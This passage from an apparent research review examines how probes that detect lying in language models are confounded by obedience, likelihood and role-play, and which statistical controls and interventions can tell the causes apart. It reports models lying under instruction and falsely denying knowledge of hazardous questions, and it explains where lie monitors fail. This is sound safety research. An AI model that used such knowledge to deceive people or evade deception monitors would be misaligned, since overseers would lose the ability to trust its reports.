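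The researchers add forced-opposite questions, in which the system prompt demands the false answer. In one example, the prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both possible replies, label "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive, and train the probe on both. In other examples, the prompt demands "Yes" and the correct answer is "No". The models gave the obedient answer more than 99% of the probability they assigned to the two options, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood in these examples.

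Affirmative statements, negated statements and forced-opposite questions each make up a third of the data. If a true statement counts as the obedient reply to "Please state a fact", truth and obedience still agree on two thirds of the examples, which gives a correlation of 1/3. The forced-opposite questions prevent a probe from fitting the labels by tracking obedience alone, but they don't make truth and obedience independent.

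The researchers also changed the place where the probe takes its activation, from the last word of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn. They tested the changes one after another on Llama:

| Version of the probe | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, activation at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Activation at the end-of-turn marker | 0.898 | 0.164 |
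| Statements placed in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

With personas, most of the improvement came from changing the position where the activation was read, and the forced-opposite questions added only the last nine points. On compliance, the position hardly mattered, and the forced-opposite questions accounted for the whole improvement. The balance was different on Gemma 4. Under the shared persona prompt, the chat version of the truth probe scored 0.215 there, and the final probe, which also had the third topic, scored 0.988.

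The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are weak evidence, because the training data were designed to put truth in conflict with compliance and likelihood. Von Klinski and colleagues say that the scores should not be surprising. The scores were not entirely guaranteed, since a rule about brackets differs from an order to say "No" and the training data contain no equivalent of Nora, but they mostly confirm that the training worked as intended.

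The persona result is stronger because the probe's training data included no flat-earthers or phrenologists, and the persona replies are free-form sentences rather than single words like the forced-opposite replies. It was also the only probe to score at least 0.900 on all three models under both the original and the shared prompts.

This evidence is limited because the shared persona prompt is structured much like a forced-opposite question. Both pair a prompt that favours a falsehood with an inserted true answer. Another limit is that the scores are averages over 15 characters, and fictional characters were the hardest on every model. With Gemma 3, the probe reached only 0.693 for the British wizard from the *Harry Potter* books. The researchers suggest that a model may have learned so much about fictional worlds that facts about them mix with facts about the real world.

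### A confounder without a name

If compliance, likelihood and persona belief caused the failures under the shared persona prompt, probes that did badly on the three tests should also have done badly there. On Llama, however, the nine earlier probes' scores under the shared prompt were almost uncorrelated with their scores on each of the three tests (correlations between −0.1 and 0.1). Nine probes are too few for a firm estimate, but the DolusChat probe is a counterexample, scoring 0.032 on compliance and 0.901 under the shared prompt. Following a bracket rule is different from playing a character, and a probe may respond to one and not the other.

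The clearest case is the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. It separated the original responses perfectly and scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but its AUROC under the shared persona prompt was 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to find.

The wording of the replies can't have reversed the ranking, because the sentences are the same in both conditions and only the prompt differs. The persona prompt itself may raise the deception score, and breaking character may raise it further. Under the original prompts, the false answers would then score higher because only they follow a persona prompt. Under the shared prompt, the true answers would score higher because only they break character. This explanation also fits the control with the assistant prompt, at least on Llama. In that control, the false answers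 break character, and the probe scored 0.991. The explanation remains a guess, because none of the three tests varies whether the model stays in character. Nora's prompt describes a belief but leaves the model free to contradict it.

Differences in wording are a bigger concern when a probe does well. Under the shared prompt, the true answer about the Moon landing cites "expert consensus" and the false one begins with "It's obvious that the government". A probe could rank these correctly by distinguishing a careful assistant from an excited conspiracy theorist, without any information about the Moon. This probably doesn't explain the success of the forced-opposite probe, because its training statements have no such difference in tone, but it could help a probe trained on role-play.

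A stricter test uses the same words for the lie and the truth. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply contains such a denial, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

They built difference-in-means directions from a model playing deceptive and honest characters. One direction, built by contrasting characters who hide what they know with characters who admit what they don't know, flagged 88% of the lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials of knowledge, but none of the honest replies in which the model said it knew the answer. The direction apparently responded to the wording of a denial, whether or not the denial was a lie.

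Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, which is above chance but below 0.733, the upper end of the usual range for random directions. On Mistral, one of the three exceeded the random range, scoring 0.784 against an upper end of 0.755, so role-play directions may sometimes contain more than wording.

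They had more success with a direction for knowledge, which contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. The same scripted denial follows each question. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 with Llama and 0.840 with Mistral, both above the random range. It scored only just above that range with Qwen and below it with Gemma, where there were just 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials still differ in the questions they answer.

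### Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie

All the persona scores depend on von Klinski and colleagues' decision to define a lie by what the default assistant believes. Cooney and colleagues instead require a lie to contradict what the model believes in context. Under that definition, if the persona prompt changes the model's belief, the character's false answer is sincere and the inserted true answer is the lie. Every label under the shared prompt then switches, so every AUROC *x* becomes 1 − *x*. The forced-opposite probe's score on Llama would fall from 0.976 to 0.024, and the "Did you lie?" probe's score on Gemma 4 would rise from 0.171 to 0.829.

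The new definition only partly explains the results of the "Did you lie?" probe. Under this definition, the original responses contain no lies, because the assistant and the character both say what they believe. Yet on Gemma 4 the probe perfectly separated the assistant's responses from the character's. Neither definition fits the probe's results in both conditions.

The right definition for a given dataset depends partly on whether its prompts change the model's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their role-play prompts may do so, and therefore use their prompted lies mainly to compare detectors. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied whether role-play changes a model's beliefs, using Llama 3.3 70B and 15 historical personas.

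Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain true and false statements and applied it to claims that are false today. The character the model was playing would have believed some of these claims, such as the idea among Darwin's contemporaries that an "aether" transmits light, and would have rejected the others. Role-play lowered the scores of the believed falsehoods less than those of the others, and did so for all 15 personas when the researchers used a system prompt. The character therefore had some effect on the activations. But the researchers conclude that prompting mainly changes what the model says and has little effect on what it represents as true.

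They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, this raised the score of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05. When someone challenged such a claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended it 14% of the time. A more thorough method of character training, which also teaches the model to describe itself as the character, raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended such claims 62% of the time.

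These results support von Klinski and colleagues' labels for characters created by a short prompt, but make them more doubtful for characters created by extensive training. The probe evidence is partly circular, because it uses a truth probe to find out what a role-playing model believes, and a similar probe was among those that did poorly under persona prompts. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related, such as how likely a statement is to appear. They also placed the claims in the user's message, so the model was reading them rather than asserting them. The rates of defence are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a probe, but the figures above come from fine-tuned models.

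Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite labels in a very similar test. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, they put true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They counted the true statements as lies because a user who gives this prompt expects falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth did little better than chance on this set.

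A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on the set itself had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. With the labels von Klinski and colleagues would have used, the probe's direction would be reversed and its AUROC would be about 0.72. The apparent failure to generalise may therefore be partly due to the labels. Ying and colleagues also found that a single linear probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying did well on every kind. This supports the case for broader training data, but the probe had to learn to treat a true statement as a lie whenever the user expected a false one.

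The assistant-based definition suits a monitor meant to protect users from false information, but a claim that a model is hiding something depends on what the model believes in context.

### False statements that deceive nobody

A model can also say false things that no reasonable listener would take seriously. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI needs stronger evidence. To test such cases, they applied the two Llama probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to replies that look deceptive but that the researchers label honest.

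Some of the tests adapt the instruction pairs. The model completes a sentence about a fact under an instruction that makes the falsehood harmless:

- **Sarcasm.** The model calls the Mona Lisa a "totally-not-overhyped" and unknown masterpiece, with a "yeah, right" to mark the irony.
- **Wrong answers only.** The user proposes a game, and the model says that the Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines.
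- **Limited knowledge.** The model speaks as an alien who has just reached Earth, or as a medieval peasant who believes that the human eye can see evil spirits.

The other tests reuse deceptive lines from the role-play scenarios. In the recital test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and repeats a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In two other versions, it paraphrases such a line or translates it into Spanish.

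Every reply counts as honest, so every alarm counts as a false positive. Both probes had false positive rates between 87% and 100% on the sarcasm, wrong-answers-only, recital and "counterfactual" sets, and below 36% on the alien, paraphrase and translation sets. On the medieval peasant set, the rate was 96% for the role-play probe and 4% for the instruction-pair probe. The role-play probe had the higher rate on every test.

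Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false content or deception as a topic, and can't distinguish a lie from a harmless recital. The recital result is the most persuasive, because the model is openly repeating a line the user supplied. The peasant result suggests the two probes have different weaknesses. If false content alone could trigger the instruction-pair probe, it should have flagged the peasant far more often than 4% of the time.

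The low rates are harder to interpret. The one published example of the alien's replies correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the probes may have flagged few replies because there was little falsehood to detect. The published paraphrase, unlike the recital, surrounds the deceptive line with an ordinary assistant's introduction and closing comment. Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole reply, so these harmless words would have lowered the average.

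The labels raise the same difficulty as the personas. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the answer about the Eiffel Tower is a lie, because the correct answer is available to the default assistant. The probe would then be right to flag it, and its high rate on "wrong answers only" would be a success. These flags are false positives only if the probe is meant to detect attempts to mislead someone.

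These tests also contain no lies for comparison. A false positive rate of 90% means the probe is useless at that threshold on such prompts, but an actual lie in the same setting might still score higher. Gupta and colleagues could find out by adding misleading replies, such as one where a player promises a right answer after the game has ended and then gives a wrong one. They present their findings as specific to these two probes and this model.

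One remedy is to add harmless falsehoods to the training data and label them honest. An undated Alignment Forum post, *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, describes trying this on a detector that had been trained on pairs of facts and lies and wrongly flagged fiction as lying. Adding pairs of creative writing and lies stopped these false alarms for logistic regression, but not for simpler methods such as difference in means. The improvement did not extend to false alarms on objective questions that don't ask for a fact, such as reasoning problems.

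## Statistical controls and what each can rule out

Researchers often use statistical controls to judge a probe on data they already have, because collecting true answers that break an instruction, or lies that nobody asked for, takes a lot of work. Each control compares the probe's result with the result that some other explanation would produce, so it can rule out only that explanation.

### Control tasks

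Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task, the random-label check for memorisation, for probes that predict parts of speech. They picked one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These labels have no linguistic meaning, and a probe can predict them in new sentences only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

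selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network scored nearly as well on random tags, its slightly higher accuracy on the real ones is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

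A confounded probe passes the random-label control because it detects real information in the activations, such as obedience, that is unrelated to the random labels. When lying and obedience coincide, a probe that detects obedience and a probe that detects lying both do well on the real labels and equally badly on the random ones. If each has an AUROC of 0.99 on the real labels and 0.55 on the random ones, each has a selectivity of 0.44, the difference between the two.

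The control also needs adapting for lie datasets. Words recur, but most replies occur only once, and no probe can predict a random label for a reply it has never seen, so the control AUROC would be close to 0.5 even for a probe that memorises heavily. To measure memorisation, a researcher has to attach the random label to something that recurs in the held-out data, such as the last word of the reply.

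Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, question whether control accuracy depends only on the probe's capacity to memorise. They gave each word a random tag and trained the same probes on GPT-2 with its normal weights and with random weights. Logistic regression predicted the random tags with 48.8% accuracy on the normal model and 35.8% on the random one. For a small neural network, the figures were 69.6% and 45.7%. The probes were the same in both cases, so control accuracy must also depend on the activations. Low selectivity can therefore also mean that the activations make word identity easy to detect, and it is safest to compare selectivity only between probes that use the same activations.

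### Shuffling labels within each level of a confounder

Random labels break the link between the label and everything else, including the confounder. A more useful control for confounding keeps that link. The researcher sorts the examples by the confounder and shuffles the labels separately within each level. If 75% of the obedient replies are lies, 75% of them still have the label "lie" afterwards, but not the same ones. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can succeed only by detecting the confounder, so its AUROC is the baseline:

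selectivity = AUROC on the real labels − AUROC on the labels shuffled within levels

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used this control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* to study the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They copied the activation at each reasoning token into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. Their probes predicted this outcome from the activation alone. However, activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a token's position.

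They therefore shuffled the outcomes among activations at the same position. Averaged over 25 tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the real probes had an AUROC of 0.836 and the control probes 0.552, a selectivity of 0.284. A separate control, which gave every position one random label, had an AUROC of 0.615. The activations thus contain some information about position, but position explains little of the real probes' success.

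The shuffled-label control rules out only position as an explanation for the probe's performance. The shuffling preserved the success rate at each position but not for each question. Some questions are easier than others, so a probe that detects easy questions would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this.

The two-label model shows two more limits. With perfect aliasing, each level contains only one label, so shuffling changes nothing and selectivity is 0 for good and bad probes alike. With 75% agreement, the difference-in-means probe has an AUROC of 0.89 on the real labels and 0.75 on the shuffled ones. Its selectivity of 0.14 correctly shows that it detects more than obedience. Yet the same probe had an AUROC of 0.16 where lying and obedience disagree. Positive selectivity shows that the target has some influence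 on the score, but it doesn't rule out influence from the confounder.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes a shuffling control for confounders that have no natural levels, such as likelihood and length. The control uses a regression to predict each measurement from the confounders, keeps the predicted part, shuffles the remainder and repeats the whole analysis. In that study, 15 measurements of partly trained networks seemed to give a 16.1% improvement in matching networks that would respond alike to a change in training. But 30 of 100 shuffled versions did at least as well, so the improvement was no larger than one might expect from the measurements' link to simple quantities such as the training loss.

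A negative result like this could also mean that the test is too weak to detect a real signal. Truong checked by adding an artificial signal to the measurements. The test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the real one. A researcher who finds low selectivity for a lie probe can do the same by adding a known shift to the activations for lies and measuring how large it must be before selectivity rises.

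### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the words instead of the activations. The researcher trains it on the same labels and data split as the probe, then subtracts its AUROC from the probe's. A small difference means the wording could explain the probe's score, as with the word-count classifier that separated test questions from user requests almost perfectly.

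*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested logistic regression probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under a system prompt that asked for honesty and once under one that asked for a false answer. The probes used the activation at the last token of the reply. Their best-layer AUROCs were between 0.998 and 1.000, while a classifier based on word frequencies stayed near 0.5.

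The difference between them grew from 0.442 for the smallest model to 0.522 for the largest. Kumar takes this growth as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways increasingly distinct from surface text. But the baseline's AUROC was 0.486 and 0.478 for the two largest models, and Kumar acknowledges that values below 0.5 inflate the difference. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) instead measures a baseline's distance from 0.5 in either direction, which treats 0.428 and 0.572 as equally informative. By that measure, the four differences are 0.442, 0.446, 0.485 and 0.478, from the smallest model to the largest, so the growth is less than half as large and no longer steady.

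Which text the baseline receives matters more. The system prompt fixes the label in Kumar's data, so a classifier that received it would separate the two classes perfectly. Kumar's baseline performed poorly, so it must have used the replies alone. But the activation at the end of a reply also depends on the system prompt, because a language model computes each activation from all the preceding text. The baseline therefore rules out simple word frequencies in the replies as an explanation, but not the system prompt.

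A fair baseline should receive everything that can influence the activation, and it should be able to succeed. *Have I Seen Enough?* studies models that answer questions about videos. Before the first layer, the activation at the probed position is identical for every example. A probe there must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the paper doesn't count that score as evidence. Elapsed time and simple pixel statistics are more demanding baselines, because either could predict whether the video has already shown enough to answer the question.

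A related control uses activations but changes the labels. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) trains a linear probe to separate two versions of a text that should not differ in the target. In one set of results, this control had an AUROC of 1.00 at every layer. When a probe can separate two wordings that easily, a near-perfect score on the main comparison is weak evidence that the probe tracks the target. Researchers could apply the same control to lie probes by training a probe to separate honest replies given under two different prompts.

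Random directions are a much weaker baseline. Heidari and colleagues tested them on all six models in their study of evaluation awareness and found AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer, against 0.7 or more for their probes. They conclude that the probes succeed because they found a real direction for evaluation. However, the AUROC averaged over many random directions is 0.5 for any dataset, because each direction is as likely as its opposite and their two AUROCs sum to 1. Only the spread is informative, and it was small, which shows that an arbitrary direction rarely separates the study's two collections of prompts. But a direction that tracks the collections' wording would also stand out from random ones.

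### Stratification

Stratification sorts the test examples by the confounder and compares lies with honest replies only within each group:

stratified AUROC = (*n*₁ · AUROC₁ + *n*₂ · AUROC₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

Here *n* is the number of ways to pair a lie with an honest reply in a group. Researchers can also give every group the same weight. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model's attempt at a problem succeeds. Its AUROC is the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed attempt at the same problem, averaged over the problems that have both kinds of attempt. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy gets 0.5, because both attempts in each pair are at the same problem.

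These are the results for four probes in the two-label model, where lying and obedience agree on 75% of the examples and obedience moves the activation twice as far:

| Probe | All examples | Within each level of obedience | Labels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LDA | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Obedience only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

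Stratification identifies the probe that detects only obedience. The difference-in-means probe still gets 0.84 within the groups, although it fails where the labels disagree, because obedience adds the same amount to every score within a group and so can't change the ranking. A monitor with a single threshold compares replies across groups, so obedience can still affect its results. Researchers should therefore also report the average score of honest replies in each group, which for this probe differs by 4 points.

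Stratification also discards data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting strength from a brain scan without relying on sex. A researcher could match men and women of equal strength, but would lose most of the strongest and weakest people, leaving the model to learn only about the middle of the range. In a lie dataset, a group with no honest replies contributes nothing. For a continuous confounder such as length, wide groups leave some confounding, and narrow ones may contain too few replies.

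### Lies and correct answers under the same prompt

Kumar's data allow a useful stratified comparison. When told to give a false answer, the models often gave the correct one anyway, in 29 to 41% of cases depending on the model. Kumar kept these replies in the "deceptive" class and reported results separately for questions where the model had lied and questions where it had not:

| Model | AUROC where the model lied | AUROC where it answered correctly |
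|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A probe that depended on the answer being false would have done much worse in the last column. Kumar concludes that these probes detect when the model is working under a deceptive prompt. They could be detecting an intention to deceive, which the model failed to carry out, or just the instruction itself. Kumar thinks the identical results favour the instruction.

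AUROCs this close to 1 can hide a difference between lies and correct answers given under the deceptive prompt, though. Suppose honest replies score about 0, correct answers under the deceptive prompt about 6, and lies about 10. Both AUROCs against honest replies would be 1, yet a threshold of 8 would separate the lies from everything else. To find out whether falsity itself affects the score, a researcher would have to compare the lies with the correct answers given under the same prompt.

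The sorting was also rough, because Kumar counted a reply as a lie if it didn't contain the exact text of the expected answer. When asked in which war *South Pacific* is set, one model answered World War II, which counted as a lie because the expected text was "WWII". Such errors make the two groups less distinct, but they are unlikely to explain why a probe for false answers would still reach 0.999 on a group of mostly correct ones.

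Kumar then had the models reply in eight styles, including those of a pirate, Shakespeare and a small child. Probes trained on the plain replies fell to an average AUROC of 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar suggests that the probes had learned incidental features of the plain replies, which the larger models replaced more thoroughly because they followed the style instructions better.

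When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average on the other four was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The added styles account for only part of these scores, because probes trained without them in the same experiment already scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four. For the 27B model, Kumar had also switched from layer 27 to layer 34, and most of the recovery from 0.485 came with that switch. Kumar chose layer 34 during the training on varied styles, so a researcher with only plain replies might not have found it.

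The experiment makes it unlikely that the retrained probes depend on one style of writing. It can't separate deception from the instruction to deceive, because every styled prompt began with either "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer". A probe that detects this instruction would pass in any style. Kumar acknowledges this and says a definitive test would need natural deception, without a system prompt instruction to deceive.

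### Residualisation

Residualisation subtracts from each activation the part that the confounders predict. If replies that are ten words longer have a first activation number that is higher by 0.2 on average, the researcher subtracts 0.2 for every ten words above the mean length. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, which applies the method to brain scans, gives the general formula:

*X̃* = *X* − *Cβ*, with *β* = *C*⁺*X*

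Each row of *X* is one reply's activation, and the same row of *C* contains that reply's confounder values. The pseudoinverse of *C*, written *C*⁺, gives the least-squares coefficients *β*, which minimize the sum of squared remainders. Researchers should estimate *β* on the training examples only and then apply it to the test examples, as in the brain-imaging study *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*. Otherwise, information from the test set leaks into training.

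One can residualise the probe's scores instead of the activations. Lu did this for probes of answer correctness, using a regression to predict each score from the response's length and average log-probability, then subtracting the prediction. Lu repeated the regression in every bootstrap sample (a random redraw of the data, used to estimate how much a result varies by chance), so the error margins include the uncertainty in the adjustment.

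In the two-label model with 75% agreement, regressing the activations on obedience removes the whole shift along *v*. The residuals are (*t* − 0.5*c*) · *u* plus noise, so the difference in means now points along *u* alone. This direction gives an AUROC of 0.92 on every kind of example when applied to the original activations. With perfect aliasing, *t* − *c* is always 0, so the residuals contain only noise and can't be used to train a probe.

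Kumar used residualisation to test whether the deception probes detect entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. People often find lying harder than telling the truth, and a model might also be less certain when it lies. Kumar estimated entropy by converting the activations at the probe's layer directly into token probabilities, then removed entropy's contribution from those activations. Across four models and three datasets, the probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.0038 and never dropped below 0.97. Deceptive replies had higher entropy in some cases and lower entropy in others.

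This is good evidence that the probes don't depend mainly on that measure of entropy, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of uncertainty or a non-linear relationship. The test is also easy to pass when the AUROC is near 1 and many features separate the classes, because removing one feature leaves the rest. In Kumar's main dataset, a probe limited to the activations' single largest direction of variation scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while a probe using five directions scored at least 0.908. The system prompt could account for all of these directions, and the entropy test would not detect this.

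### Confounders measured with error

Residualisation removes only what the researcher has measured. Suppose a language model rates how fully each reply obeys its prompt, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of their variance comes from real differences in obedience and the rest from rating errors. The ratings can then predict at most 80% of the variance in real obedience, so at least 20% of that variance remains after residualisation.

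The remainder can look like evidence for the target. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* gives a formula for the correlation between two variables *X* and *Y* after adjustment for a third, *Z*, whose measurement has reliability *ρ*:

adjusted correlation = (*r*_XY − *ρR*_XZ*R*_YZ) / √((1 − *ρR*²_XZ)(1 − *ρR*²_YZ))

Suppose a probe's score depends only on obedience, and the score and the lie label each have a correlation of 0.8 with actual obedience, as opposed to rated obedience. The score then has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with lying, all of it due to obedience. Adjusting for obedience reduces this correlation to 0 if the obedience ratings are perfect, but only to 0.26 if their reliability is 0.8, and to 0.47 if it is 0.5. A researcher might therefore report that the probe detects lying "beyond obedience" when it doesn't detect lying at all.

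More data make the mistake worse. With 100 replies, a correlation of 0.26 is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, and with 10,000 replies it is about 26. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found that the false-positive rate of common analyses of this kind can reach nearly 100% when samples are large, and that it peaks at moderate reliability. A later derivation, *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, disputes the related claim that the bias left after adjustment doesn't always grow as the confounder's measurement gets worse. In the example above, the bias does always grow.

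One remedy is to have two raters judge the same replies independently. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their ratings estimates the reliability, and the formula then shows how large a correlation the confounder alone could produce. But two language models may make the same errors, which would make the reliability estimate too high. Choosing confounders that the researcher sets directly, such as a formatting rule, also helps, because a program can check these almost without error.

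### Adjusting for part of the target

Residualisation can also remove too much. If a model becomes less confident because it is lying, low confidence is an effect of the target, not a confounder. In the two-label model, if obedience plays no role and the confidence measure is the lie label plus random noise of equal variance, the probe along *u* has an AUROC of 0.92. Residualising on confidence lowers this to 0.74, although nothing was wrong with the probe.

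Adjustment also removes part of the target signal when it covers part of the target's definition. For example, a researcher studying deception might remove everything related to the listener's beliefs in order to exclude a general skill at modelling other people. This would also remove much of what separates deception from an innocent mistake.

A large drop in AUROC after residualisation has at least two possible explanations. The probe may have relied on a confounder, or the adjustment may have removed part of the target, and the AUROC is the same in either case. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which properties to treat as confounders, based on assumptions about what causes what. This is hard for response likelihood. Low likelihood is an effect of the lie if it arises because the model is saying something it has learned not to say, but it is a confounder if it arises because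 the researcher inserted a reply the model would never write.

### Estimating correlated concepts together

Many controls deal with one confounder at a time, but possible confounders are often correlated with one another as well as with the target. If a dataset's lies involve obedience, role-play and emotional pressure, separate probes may detect all three in the activations without showing which of them matters. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) propose estimating such variables together. They developed the method for neural networks that classify medical images. These networks can depend on shortcuts such as a patient's sex or the scanner's settings.

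The method needs a few hundred examples with a value for each concept and for the outcome. Partial least squares first finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts this pair from the data and looks for the next, until a new pair adds less than 1%. The share of a layer's variance that component *i* explains is

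share_*i* = ‖*γ*_*i*‖² · Var(*h*_*i*) · *R*²_*i* / Var(*H*)

where *H* is the layer's activations, *h*_*i* is the weighted sum of activation numbers, *γ*_*i* describes how strongly each number in the activation depends on that sum, and *R*²_*i* is the part of *h*_*i* that the concepts predict. These shares and an unexplained remainder add up to 1.

The method then divides each share among the original concepts by adding them to a regression one at a time, largest weight first, and crediting each only with the additional amount it explains. In an invented example, obedience alone explains 60% of a component, lying alone explains 50%, and the two together explain 65%. If obedience has the larger weight, it gets 60% and lying gets 5%. If lying has the larger weight, it gets 50% and obedience gets 15%. The data don't determine which concept should get the overlap, and Rane and colleagues chose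 this rule because it reduces false positives.

One test of ICON decomposition used simulated images with 100 candidate concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the network's activations. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON decomposition. A second test used a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a certain microscope artefact. In the test data, the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. Linear probes assigned the artefact up to 12% of total importance, while ICON decomposition assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers.

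Rane and colleagues had no known answer to check against in two brain-scan experiments, so they tested the results in other ways. A network that predicted binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy seemed to rely mainly on sex. When they retrained it on data where sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a network that predicts age, linear probes ranked employment status highest among the concepts other than age, but ICON decomposition gave it almost no importance. An independent statistical test also found no significant link between employment status and the prediction after controlling for age and other concepts. About 22% of the variance in the predictions remained unexplained.

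The unexplained share is a useful sign that the list of concepts may be incomplete. It doesn't show which concept is missing, and it also includes any concept that the network encodes non-linearly. Rane and colleagues add that the method is observational, so its findings need separate tests.

ICON decomposition divides up the variance of a whole layer, and lying could explain only 1% of that variance even if a probe detects lies perfectly. The rule for overlaps would also favour obedience in the two-label model, where obedience moves the activation further than lying does. To find out what drives a particular probe, a researcher can analyse the probe's score instead. The score is a single number, and in the simulation an ordinary regression on all the concepts at once did slightly better than ICON decomposition for single numbers.

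In the two-label model, regressing the difference-in-means probe's scores on both labels recovers the weights of 1 for lying and 2 for obedience, which selectivity and the stratified AUROC did not reveal. But if the two labels were perfectly aliased, weights of 3 and 0 would fit the scores equally well.

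## Intervening on the model's activations

Statistical controls take a model's activations as they come. An intervention changes one thing in the model or its input, keeps the rest the same and measures what happens. Researchers use interventions to ask two questions about a probe, which they often merge:

- Does the probe's score change when the confounder changes and the target stays the same?
- Does the model's behaviour change when the activations change along the probe's direction?

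What affects a probe's score is a separate question from whether the model uses the probe's direction to produce its output. A probe may respond only to lying even though changing the activations along its direction has no effect on the next word. If a probe mostly tracks obedience, changing the activations along its direction may have a large effect, because obedience influences what a model writes.

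### Changing the confounder and measuring the score

In the two-label model, the difference-in-means probe trained with 75% agreement between lying and obedience points along *u* + 0.5*v*, and its average score is *t* + 2*c*. Changing *c* from −1 to +1 while *t* stays the same raises the score by 4. Changing *t* while *c* stays the same raises it by only 2. Other probes in the same model give different pairs of numbers:

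| Probe | Direction | Change when lying flips | Change when obedience flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying only | *u* | 2 | 0 |
| LDA, 75% agreement | *u* + 0.125*v* | 2 | 1 |
| Difference in means, 75% agreement | *u* + 0.5*v* | 2 | 4 |
| Difference in means, 100% agreement | *u* + *v* | 2 | 8 |

The scale of a probe's score is arbitrary, so a researcher should report both changes. In this model, the ranking on examples where the labels disagree reverses once the second change exceeds the first. The intervention works even in the last row, where statistical controls fail, because the researcher has made new examples in which only one label changes.

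The simplest way to make them is with matched pairs of prompts. A researcher can take the bracket rules from von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test and insert the reply "[13]" to "What is 7+6?" twice, once after the rule for square brackets and once after the rule for parentheses. The reply is true both times but obeys only the first rule, so the difference in score measures the effect of obedience. Replacing "[13]" with "[11]" under the same rule measures the effect of making the reply false. Repeating both comparisons with replies in parentheses cancels any effect of the rules' wording.

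A matched pair changes the prompt, which also changes everything the model computes from it. To find out which internal state affects the score, researchers change the activations directly. They can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations, or use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift.

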